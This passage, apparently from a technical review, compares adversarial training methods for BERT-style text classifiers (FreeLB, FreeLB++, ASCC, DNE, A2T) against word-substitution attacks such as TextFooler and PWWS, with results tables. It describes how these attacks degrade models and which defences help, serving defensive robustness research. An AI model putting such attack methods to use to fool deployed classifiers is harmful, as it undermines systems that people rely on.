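The benchmark also probably tested FreeLB with a radius at least 15 times smaller than its developers normally chose. Li and colleagues cite the FreeLB paper for a typical radius of 0.01, but Zhu and colleagues used that value only for WNLI, and 0.15 to 0.6 on the other GLUE tasks. The FreeLB model in the main comparison scored 31.6 percent under TextFooler and 43.9 under BERT-Attack, close to the 30.5 and 43.6 reported for a radius of 0.01. If that model did use a radius of about 0.01, part of FreeLB++'s advantage comes from undoing the reduction. Even at 0.1, still below the developers'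 usual range, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rises to 36.1 percent.

### Too many steps

Taking more steps helps only up to a point. In Li and colleagues' experiments, FreeLB++ and PGD without projection both had their best clean accuracy at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without projection. Both measures fell after their peaks. Li and colleagues suggest that a long search produces inputs that no longer resemble the original text, and that training on them makes the model worse at ordinary language.

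Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, offer a way to explain why PGD reaches its peak earlier. Let aᵢ be the amount by which step i raises the loss. To a first approximation, training with k steps then minimises:

$$L_{\text{PGD}}\approx L(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i,\qquad L_{\text{FreeLB}}\approx L(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{k-i+1}{k}\,a_i$$

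The weights shrink in FreeLB's formula because it averages over the k points on the path, and the last step affects only one of them. If all the steps raise the loss equally, PGD gives the adversarial part about twice as much weight as FreeLB does. A PGD search should therefore disturb training more than a FreeLB search of the same length.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, the short film reviews, agree with this. Longer steps raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy, and with the longest steps training no longer converged. PGD became more robust than FreeLB but lost more clean accuracy. This contradicts the impression from Li and colleagues' benchmark that a larger search does not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In another experiment, Zhu, Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps multiplied by the step length at 0.4. PGD was most robust with five or six steps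 and less so with two or seven, so robustness does not depend only on the size of the region.

### TA-VAT and the distribution of the shift

Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, changed how the search distributes a shift over the tokens. TA-VAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training) keeps a table with one stored shift for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a new text, the search starts from that token's stored shift instead of random noise, then saves the new shift to the table.

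TA-VAT also scales the shifts token by token. It divides the length of each token's shift by the length of the longest one in the text and multiplies the updated shift by this ratio, so tokens with large shifts keep most of them and the others move less. A limit on the whole text still applies. The algorithm then adds a second, FreeLB-style shift with its own limit of the same size, so the combined shift can be up to twice the radius.

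The method was meant mainly to improve accuracy, and it did. On RTE, a small BERT scored 63.5 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0 with FreeLB and 74.0 with TA-VAT. Part of this gain is possible without adversarial training during fine-tuning. When Li and Qiu added the stored shifts to BERT's embedding table and then fine-tuned the model normally, it scored 72.0 percent on RTE. Shifts learned on a different task, MRPC, still gave 69.0.

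TA-VAT and FreeLB performed almost equally against attacks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so the distribution of the shift seems to matter less for robustness than the length of the search.

Li and Qiu's own robustness test gives a much less favourable result, which suggests that the training makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 13.6 percent for ordinary BERT to 15.8 percent for TA-VAT, and the attack success rate hardly moved, from about 85 to 84 percent. However, TextFooler had to change 17.3 percent of the words on average instead of 6.1, and make 2,093 queries instead of 1,134. If the attacker had been limited to changing 10 percent of the words, many of these attacks would presumably have failed, and the same model would have looked considerably more robust.

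### Repeated tests on other models and tasks

Four later papers reran FreeLB or FreeLB++, mostly as baselines for new defences. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested the original FreeLB on BERT and RoBERTa under Li and colleagues' limits. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested FreeLB++ under the same limits, added QNLI, which matches questions to passages, and averaged results over five training runs. *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared FreeLB with FreeLB++ on IMDB and SST-2. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested only the original FreeLB. The table gives percent accuracy under TextFooler. FreeLB++ uses 30 steps in Zhu, Gu and colleagues' rows.

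| Test | Dataset | Model | Ordinary | FreeLB | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 19.1 | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Hoang and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 36.8 | 49.9 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | AG News | RoBERTa | 41.0 | 52.0 | – |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 10.2 | – | 54.7 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 20.5 | 32.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 10.3 | 29.4 | 45.3 |
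| Hoang and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 11.9 | 28.9 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | IMDB | RoBERTa | 11.4 | 29.8 | – |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 7.7 | – | 44.2 |
| Zhu, Gu and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 30.7 | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 24.5 | 27.5 | – |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | QNLI | BERT | 21.5 | – | 45.6 |
| Zhu, Gu and colleagues | SST-2 | BERT | 32.8 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
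| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | SST-2 | BERT | 8.1 | 10.0 | – |

In four tests on AG News, ordinary BERT scores between 10.2 and 36.8 percent, even though three of the tests follow the same published limits. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable. For example, FreeLB's 49.9 percent in one paper is close to FreeLB++'s 51.5 percent in another, but the baseline was much higher in the first paper.

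The gains within each paper are more consistent. On AG News, FreeLB adds 11 to 13 points in every test, including the one on RoBERTa. On IMDB, it adds 17 to 19 points in three tests but only 3 or 4 in the other two. FreeLB++ gives large gains over ordinary training on AG News, IMDB and QNLI, so its gains are not limited to one team's code or one dataset.

The evidence is weakest on SST-2. FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 2.9 points under TextFooler, a difference that could be due to chance with 872 texts. It did slightly worse under TextBugger, with 47.4 percent against FreeLB's 48.2. Under BAE, another attack that takes its replacement words from BERT, it scored 42.9 percent against 46.7. Text length may partly explain these results. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, and the radius applies to the whole text. A shift of length 1, spread evenly, moves each of 17 tokens by 0.24 but each of 200 tokens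 by only 0.07. A small radius therefore restricts long texts more, so they have more to gain from a larger one.

Li and colleagues left out attacks that search over many combinations of replacements, because they are slow and did poorly within the query limit. Zhu, Gu and colleagues ran two of these attacks on SST-2, and here the larger search region helped. Under PSO, which moves a population of candidate texts toward the most damaging ones, accuracy was 23.9 percent for ordinary BERT, 27.8 percent for FreeLB and 38.4 percent for FreeLB++ with 50 steps. Under FastGA, a genetic algorithm, accuracy was 39.2, 42.9 and 49.2 percent, respectively.

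FreeLB++ looks less robust under white-box attacks. Li, Zhou and colleagues used two, T-PGD and SemAttack. Under T-PGD, FreeLB++ scored 19.6 percent on AG News and 15.5 on IMDB, better than ordinary BERT (8.8 and 3.0) but worse than InfoBERT (32.1 and 25.4). Under SemAttack, it did well on AG News, with 58.2 percent, but scored only 3.4 on IMDB, against 1.3 for ordinary BERT. Its IMDB score under TextFooler was 44 percent, so a good result under one attack does not show that the model will resist another.

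There is less evidence on models newer than BERT. Zhu, Gu and colleagues applied FreeLB++ to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but only together with edited training texts, so the effect of the larger search cannot be separated from that of the edited texts. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 38.8 to 52.1 percent for RoBERTa and from 53.7 to 60.4 percent for DeBERTa. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used PGD alone, and accuracy under attack rose much less, from 6.2 to 11.5 percent for RoBERTa and from 12.6 to 14.0 percent for DeBERTa. Both models lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

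### Matching text edits with embedding shifts

None of these tests explains why shifting embeddings should protect against edits. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, looked for a connection by asking how large an embedding shift must be to affect a model as much as a given edit. If S is the original text, S′ the edited one and f the model's output, they measure the effect of the edit as:

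$$\Gamma=\frac{\|f(S')-f(S)\|}{\|f(S')\|\,\|f(S)\|}$$

They then search for the smallest matching shift. They start at a radius of zero, increase it by 0.01 at a time, and run 15 steps of PGD at each radius. When the effect of the shift comes within 0.005 of Γ, they record the radius. If the effect jumps well past Γ, they discard the pair.

They did this for thousands of edits to IMDB and AG News texts, some made by TextFooler and some by replacing random words. With ordinary BERT on IMDB, 82 percent of the matched TextFooler edits had a radius of 0.3 or less, although the edits changed up to 30 words. That is well within the range FreeLB uses on GLUE. This seems to support the training, since most edits affect the output no more than an embedding shift that the training could cover.

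Li, Ren and colleagues also trained a model, the PerturbScorer, to predict the matching radius from the text and its edits. They scored it by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. For TextFooler edits to IMDB reviews, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured radii, compared with 0.52 for counting the changed words. The matching radius is thus predictable, at least within one dataset. A scorer trained on AG News and tested on random edits to IMDB reviews did no better than counting the changed words (0.48 against 0.49).

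### Why an equal effect does not guarantee protection

Two changes can have the same effect on a model for different reasons, and training may remove only one of those effects. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + 0.1x₂, and an edit moves x₂ by 10. The score changes by 1. A shift of length 1, almost entirely along x₁, has the same effect, so the method would match the two. Adversarial training might then reduce the weight on x₁ to 0.2. The worst shift of length 1 would now change the score by only 0.22, so the model is much more robust inside the ball. The edit would still change the score by 1, and the radius needed to match it would have grown from about 1 to about 4.5.

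Li, Ren and colleagues also measured a model trained with FreeLB, so their counts allow a rough check for this pattern. The table shows the share of matched edits with a radius above 0.3.

| Dataset | Edits | Ordinary BERT | FreeLB-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random words | 3% | 11% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 18% | 35% |
| AG News | Random words | 3% | 47% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 19% | 63% |

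After FreeLB training, matching the edits took longer shifts in all four cases. If the training had weakened edits and shifts equally, the matching radii would have stayed about the same. Li, Ren and colleagues found that the FreeLB-trained model resisted both kinds of change better than ordinary BERT, so its resistance to shifts probably improved more than its resistance to edits. Protection carried over only partly from embeddings to text. The shares are approximate because the search discarded up to a quarter of the pairs in some settings.

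Li, Ren and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that adversarial training works because it narrows the gap between text edits and embedding shifts, and they note that the PerturbScorer's predictions were usually more accurate for FreeLB-trained models. But predicting a radius accurately does not show that training inside it makes the edit harmless. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of change can have similar effects without being equal. They did not run a direct test, which would train a model on the matched shifts and then attack it with the corresponding edits.

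## The view that a norm ball is the wrong set of changes

A text edit can fall far outside the norm ball used in training even if it affects the model no more than a small embedding shift does. Dong and colleagues therefore keep adversarial training but replace the ball with the convex hull of the embeddings of a word's permitted replacements.

### When the embedding attacker is stronger

Training on edited text requires edits that leave the label correct. Zhu and colleagues saw no clear way to produce these without human judges, because a word's meaning depends on its context, so they chose small embedding shifts within a norm ball instead. But their claim that an attacker who makes such shifts is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text holds only if the ball contains those text edits.

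Suppose an attacker replaces some words of a text and the number of tokens stays the same. If e(w) is the embedding of token w and C is the set of changed positions, the edit moves the embedding matrix by:

$$\|X'-X\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in C}\|e(w'_i)-e(w_i)\|^2}$$

The ball contains this edit only if the distance is at most ε. If it contains no edits, the two attackers share only one input, the original text, and neither is stronger.

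No radius is large enough to include edits that change the number of tokens.

### How far apart words lie

For MNLI, Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 0.2. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 30 tokens, moves each token's embedding by 0.2/√30, or about 0.037. Whether that is far depends on the distances between embeddings.

These distances are easiest to estimate for Miyato and colleagues' model, because they normalised the embeddings. Each of the 256 coordinates has a variance of 1, so the difference between two unrelated words has a variance of 2 in each coordinate. The expected squared distance is 2 × 256 = 512, so the distance is about 22.6. Their radius of 5 is about 0.3 per word in an average review, or about a seventieth of the distance between two unrelated words.

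After adversarial training, similar words are closer together, but still too far apart for an attacker to move one to another. The nearest neighbour of "great" had a cosine distance of about 0.16, which corresponds to a distance of about 9 for two vectors of the typical length, 16. An attacker who used the entire radius to move "great" straight towards its neighbour would get just over halfway.

BERT's embeddings are not normalised, so the distances between them have to be measured. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured them for BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT with 128 numbers per embedding, using the max norm, which is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Across the model's 30,522 tokens, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106 and the minimum was 0.030.

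FreeLB uses the Euclidean norm, so these figures need converting. In 128 dimensions, the Euclidean distance between two points is between 1 and √128 (about 11.3) times the max-norm distance. The median Euclidean distance to the nearest token is therefore between 0.106 and 1.20. If the differences between coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, the median is around 0.4.

Even the lower limit of 0.106 is almost three times as far as FreeLB moves each of 30 tokens, which is 0.037. An attacker could instead move one token by the full 0.2, but that would reach a typical token's nearest neighbour only if the true distance were near the bottom of the range. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues tuned their radii on RoBERTa, whose embeddings may have a different scale.

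The result is clearer for SMART and ALUM, whose radius of 0.00001 is already in the max norm. In BERT-tiny, the closest pair of tokens is 3,000 times that radius apart, and the median distance is about 10,000 times the radius. Unless the embeddings of larger models are thousands of times closer together, these methods never train on a shift as large as a single word replacement.

Attackers usually replace several words, which increases the distance further. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, an attacker can change about 20 words of an average IMDB review. If each replacement is 0.4 from the original word, the whole edit has length √20 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8, nine times FreeLB's radius for MNLI. Many synonyms are not nearest neighbours and would be farther away.

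Enlarging the ball to 1.8 creates the opposite problem, because the limit applies to the whole text and the search could now move a single token by 1.8, 4.5 times the distance to the replacement. That could carry "good" past its synonyms to "bad", and training would still use the original label. FreeLB++ searches a larger region of this kind, and its better results under attack suggest that the benefit of including more of the edits can outweigh the harm from wrong labels.

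### Turning shifted embeddings back into words

Jain and colleagues checked random noise by mapping each shifted embedding back to the nearest token. The same check can show whether adversarial shifts resemble edits. A token can change only if its embedding has moved at least half the distance to another token. If the token is unchanged, the shift stopped well short of any replacement in that direction.

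Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, ran this test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta. They took one adversarial step with a limit of 0.1 over the whole text, then looked up the token nearest to each shifted embedding by cosine similarity. Across six tasks, including emotion recognition and news summarisation, the nearest token was always the original one, and its similarity exceeded that of any other token by at least 0.07.

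Liu, Yu and colleagues think this is why the shifts are largely imperceptible at the token level. It means that a model defended this way is trained only on small displacements of the original text, never on a different text.

A long enough search does reach other tokens. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) mapped the embeddings back to tokens after about 30 steps of FreeLB++. In a news item about golf, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". The new words are neither synonyms of the old ones nor grammatical in context. The item is still recognisably about sport, so its topic label remains correct, but similar changes to a film review could easily reverse its sentiment.

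Formento and colleagues produced this example with an extreme step length of 5, whereas Zhu and colleagues used at most 0.15 on the main GLUE tasks. The example shows that an unrestricted search can move far from the original text, but it doesn't show how often FreeLB++ does so with shorter steps. Formento and colleagues also found that training with too many steps, and hence with frequent token changes, made the model less robust. This agrees with the peak that Li and colleagues found when they varied the number of steps.

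### Smoothness inside the ball and beyond it

Training could still protect against edits outside the ball if the smoothness it creates extended that far, but the training objective doesn't require that. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the model is right whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the ball has a radius of 0.2, and the margin is 5 throughout the ball and then falls by 10 for each unit of distance beyond it. The adversarial loss is the same as if the margin were 5 everywhere, but the model fails at a distance of 0.7 from the original text.

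A guarantee outside the ball requires a limit on how steeply the margin can fall along the whole way to the edited text. If the slope never exceeds K, then:

$$m(X')\ \ge\ m(X)-K\,\|X'-X\|_F$$

Every edit shorter than m(X)/K then leaves the prediction unchanged. Training inside the ball may lower the slope there, but the inequality also requires the slope limit to hold between the ball and the edit.

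Zhu and colleagues' measurements on RTE allow a rough estimate of this assumption's effect. For the ordinary RoBERTa, the median loss was 0.00045 before the attack, and the worst shift raised it by about 0.00051. With two labels, these losses correspond to a margin of about 7.7 before the attack and 6.9 after it. If the margin kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about ten times the radius. For the FreeLB model, the margin fell from 7.8 to about 7.2, so it would reach zero at about 14 times the radius.

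On this estimate, FreeLB extends the safe distance by about 40 percent. That would be a real gain, but the estimate combines medians from different texts and assumes a straight line. That assumption may not hold, because Zhu and colleagues cite image research in which PGD training with few steps left the loss highly non-linear near the training examples, and FreeLB takes only two or three steps.

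Formal proofs of robustness to embedding changes do not establish robustness to word replacements either. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to certify that a model's behaviour stays the same everywhere in a region around an input. For BERT-tiny, it certified the predicted label of 95 out of 100 film-review sentences at a max-norm radius of 0.002, about 7 percent of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary. They therefore present their certificates as covering continuous shifts, not word replacements.

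### Training inside the convex hull

Dong and colleagues chose the convex hull because it is the smallest convex region that contains every permitted replacement, and because it still allows a gradient search. The hull of two words is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is normally a triangle.

Each point in the hull is a weighted average. If s_{i1}, s_{i2} and so on are the i-th word and its permitted replacements, the search may use any embedding of the form:

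$$\hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,e(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

For example, weights of 0.7 on "film" and 0.3 on "movie" give a point three tenths of the way from "film" to "movie". The method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), searches over the weights instead of the shift. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the search stays in the hull without projection.

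Most points in the hull still correspond to no word. ASCC therefore penalises the search for mixing words evenly. The penalty is the entropy of the weights, H, which is zero when one word has all the weight. For two words it is 0.69 at equal weights and only 0.06 at weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The full objective is:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_w\ -\log p(y\mid X)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat X)\big]-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(w_i)\Big]$$

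The search looks for a mixture of words that changes the model's prediction as much as possible, while an entropy penalty keeps the mixture close to real words. Training then reduces that change, as in virtual adversarial training. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, adding the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, from 61.6 to 75.7 percent. Staying close to real words therefore matters even inside the hull.

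Dong and colleagues compared the sizes of the regions by projecting word vectors onto a plane. On average, the hull covered 8.4 percent of the area of the smallest ball containing the same words, and 29.2 percent of the area of the smallest box. The difference is far greater in the full space, which has hundreds of dimensions. A word and eight synonyms span at most eight dimensions, so their hull has no volume in that space. A ball extends in every dimension, and most of its directions lead to no synonym.

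The table shows an LSTM's percent accuracy on IMDB. The Genetic attack breeds successive generations of edited texts. The "gradient-chosen words" method trains on real replacements from the synonym set and uses the gradient to choose them, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did for characters.

| Training | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
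| Box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Gradient-chosen words | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

The hull does far better than the ball, but the two differ in more than shape. The ball is the only adversarial region in the table that doesn't use the synonym set from which the attacks draw their replacements. Training on gradient-chosen words uses no region, yet it achieves most of the hull's advantage over the ball. Much of the gain may therefore come from using the attacker's synonym set in training.

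The balls were also small. Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 per word on normalised embeddings and reported the best result. In the 256-dimensional embeddings that Miyato and colleagues used, a radius of 1 would be less than a twentieth of the distance between unrelated words. The experiment is good evidence against small balls, but it did not test one large enough to contain the synonyms.

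ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the Genetic attack from 16.4 to 70.2 percent but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2 to 77.5 percent, a much larger drop than on the LSTM. Norm-ball training usually leaves clean accuracy about the same or improves it.

### Why synonyms move together

The hull also changes which embeddings the training updates. In norm-ball training, the shifted embedding is e(w) + δ, and the algorithm treats δ as a constant, so the update changes the embedding of the word in the text but not those of its synonyms. In the hull, the mixed embedding depends on every word with a positive weight, so a single update adjusts all of their embeddings. Training the model to give the same answer for "film", "movie" and everything between them encourages it to treat the two embeddings alike.

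Dong and colleagues tested how much of the protection lies in the embedding table. They froze the table from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on top of it in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the Genetic attack was 73.4 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for an LSTM using GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. A convolutional network using the same ASCC table scored 71.9 percent, compared with 8.6 percent with GloVe.

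An embedding table that protects new models without further adversarial training has probably given synonyms similar embeddings. Norm-ball training has no comparable mechanism because it doesn't use information about which words are synonyms.

### Sampling from a wider hull

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had already trained models on points inside the convex hull. Their method, DNE, draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Depending on the distribution's settings, nearly all the weight can fall on a single word or be spread about evenly across the words. Starting from the random point these weights define, DNE takes several gradient steps that increase the model's error and trains on every point along the way, much as FreeLB does.

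At test time, DNE also makes several copies of the text, replaces each word's embedding with a random point in that word's hull, and averages the model's predictions. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", the random points come from the hull of "movie", which may include words that are not listed as synonyms of "film". DNE therefore widens the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, with lower weights.

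The wider hull was the most important part of the method. The table shows how many points of accuracy DNE lost on IMDB when Zhou and colleagues removed each part. The full method scored 86.2 percent on clean text, 81.4 percent under PWWS and 75.4 percent under the Genetic attack.

| Part removed | Clean | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of synonyms | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
| Gradient search | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
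| Joint updates of synonyms | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| Averaging at test time | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

Without the gradient search for worst-case points, DNE trains only on random points in the hull, and its accuracy under the Genetic attack falls by nearly half. Random noise may be enough to improve accuracy on ordinary text, but the search matters for robustness here.

However, the wider hull weakens the geometric argument. Zhou and colleagues assume that every point in a word's hull keeps the text's meaning. That is already doubtful for a mixture of two words, and more doubtful for synonyms of synonyms. If "cool" is listed as a synonym of both "great" and "chilly", the widened hull of "great" contains "chilly". The best version of DNE therefore loses some of the precision that is supposed to distinguish a hull from a ball.

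DNE lowered an LSTM's clean accuracy on IMDB by only 1.6 points and raised its accuracy under the Genetic attack from 0 to 77.2 percent. For BERT on SNLI's sentence pairs, accuracy under the same attack rose from 19.9 to 61.6 percent, but training on attacked sentences already gave 58.2 percent. The defence and the attacks used the same source of synonyms, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

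### When the attacker uses different synonyms

Li and colleagues object that a defender cannot control which words an attacker uses. In their benchmark, they gave the defences synonym sets built from GloVe vectors, while the attackers' sets came from counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that neighbouring words are true synonyms. They then repeated the AG News tests, giving the defences the attacker's set. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack, in percent. FreeLB and FreeLB++ use no synonym set, so they have only one result for each attack.

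| Training | TextFooler, same set | TextFooler, different set | TextBugger, same set | TextBugger, different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| FreeLB | – | 31.6 | – | 32.9 |
| FreeLB++ | – | 51.5 | – | 55.9 |

Under TextFooler, DNE loses 16.2 points when the synonym sets differ, and ASCC loses 10.8. Both then score slightly below FreeLB, even though the benchmark probably ran FreeLB with a smaller radius than its developers normally used. Changing the defence's synonym set changes clean accuracy by less than a point.

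The two sets overlapped considerably. About 70 percent of the words in the defenders' set also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words, the attackers' set included 73 percent of the defenders' synonyms. These figures do not show what share of the attackers' replacements the defences had trained on, which would be more useful. But they suggest a partial mismatch is enough to remove much of the protection.

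The experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise, because the defenders' synonym set was also worse. GloVe places words together when they occur in similar contexts, so the neighbours of "good" can include "bad". Li and colleagues note that GloVe's neighbours are not guaranteed to be synonyms. A hull built from such neighbours trains the model to ignore differences that matter, so a defender with a better synonym set might lose less accuracy. The harm would be greater in judging sentiment than in sorting news by topic, and the results on IMDB fit that pattern. ASCC's clean accuracy there was 87.8 percent, against 92.1 for ordinary BERT, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 19.4 percent, against 29.4 for FreeLB.

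FreeLB++ scored higher under both attacks without any synonym set than DNE and ASCC did with the attacker's own synonym set. If the shape of the region were decisive, DNE and ASCC, which use the hull, should have scored higher. The geometric objection explains well why small balls protect so little, but searching far enough can apparently make up for a poor shape, at least on this dataset.

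## Comparisons with training on altered text

A developer can use an attack to edit the training texts instead of shifting their embeddings, then train the model on the edited texts with their original labels. This trains the model on real word replacements, which small embedding shifts never reach. But finding each edit requires a slow search, and some edits make the original label wrong. Researchers who ran the same attacks on models trained with each method disagree about which gives better protection.

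### Ways of training on edited text

The simplest way to train on altered text is to attack a trained model once, add the altered texts to the training data and train again. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call this offline augmentation. The alterations target the old model rather than the one being trained. Ivgi and Berant compared it with online augmentation, which attacks the current model at every training step. Online augmentation made models much more robust on film reviews and on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Offline augmentation did no better than adding four to eight randomly reworded copies of each text, which was about ten times faster. Offline augmentation is therefore a weak baseline for comparing other defences with training on altered text.

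*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces a compromise called A2T ("attacking to training"). Before each adversarial pass through the training data, A2T attacks texts until the number it has successfully altered equals 20 percent of the dataset. It ranks the words in a text by the size of the loss gradient at each embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

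On IMDB, this training cut the A2T attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9 to 12.7 percent. TextFooler's success rate, which the training had not targeted, fell from 85.0 to 66.0 percent. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the training made the model much less vulnerable to A2T but left it almost as vulnerable to TextFooler. A2T's success rate fell from 53.3 to 15.6 percent, while TextFooler's fell only from 97.5 to 92.2 percent.

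### Three kinds of training on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues compared three kinds of training, using short reviews (MR) and IMDB. Data augmentation rewrites texts without attacking the model, either by translating them into another language and back or by masking words and having a language model fill the gaps (SSMBA). Input-space training uses attacks, and they chose A2T, BERT-Attack, and a version of A2T that takes its replacements from BERT. For embedding-space training, they used PGD and a SMART-like penalty on changes in output.

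The table shows attack success rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Training | MR: TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average | IMDB: TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 33.8 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 62.0 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 46.4 | 63.8 |
| SSMBA | 79.8 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 | 61.0 |
| Back-translation | 72.8 | 30.4 | 47.1 | 75.6 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
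| A2T | 77.9 | 27.6 | 44.1 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 86.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 35.3 | 59.5 |
| A2T with BERT's words | 79.7 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 43.7 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.3 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 74.7 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 | 52.6 |
| Embedding PGD | 87.8 | 20.9 | 52.9 | 80.7 | 60.5 | 94.7 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Embedding output penalty | 88.6 | 22.3 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

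Embedding-space training barely lowered the average attack success rate on MR and raised it on IMDB. All three kinds of training on edited text lowered it on both datasets. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on edited text is better for robustness and embedding-space training is better for generalisation.

They think input-space training does best because it can use the same kind of edits as the attacker, but two of their results don't fit this well. Back-translation, which involves no attack, had by far the lowest average on IMDB. Under the A2T attack, embedding PGD did better on both datasets than the model trained on A2T. One possible reason for the A2T result is that the attack uses embedding gradients to choose words, and embedding-space training may make those gradients less useful. TextFooler, which does not rely on them, succeeded more often after embedding-space training.

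The comparison also seems to understate what A2T training can do. Altinisik and colleagues' A2T model reduced the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB only from 59.5 to 51.1 percent, a far smaller drop than Yoo and Qi found. The model also lost accuracy on ordinary text, whereas Yoo and Qi's models gained accuracy on three of four datasets.

The evidence that embedding-space training generalises better than input-space training comes from PGD. Models trained on MR and tested on Yelp business reviews scored 87.1 percent with ordinary training, 88.2 with PGD and 80.4 to 83.6 with input-space training. The output penalty, also an embedding-space method, scored only 81.8 percent.

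Embedding-space training was much faster than input-space training here. Four passes through IMDB took 79 minutes with ordinary training, 158 with PGD and about 1,500 to 1,600 with input-space training. But this PGD used only three steps and a radius of 0.003, about a thirty-fifth of the lowest estimate of the distance between a typical token in BERT-tiny and its nearest neighbour.

### SemRoDe and a stronger embedding baseline

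Formento and colleagues compared the two approaches using FreeLB++ with 30 steps, a much stronger embedding-space method. They attacked 500 texts per model under limits close to those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and the attacks could change up to 30 percent of the words. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. For both TextFooler rows, BERT was trained with edited versions of a tenth of the training texts. The equal-weight version gives the loss on edited texts the same weight as the loss on original texts.

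| Training | AG News, clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | MR, clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 56.2 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 41.4 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| TextFooler texts added | 95.4 | 66.4 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 85.6 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| TextFooler texts, equal weight | 96.4 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 86.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
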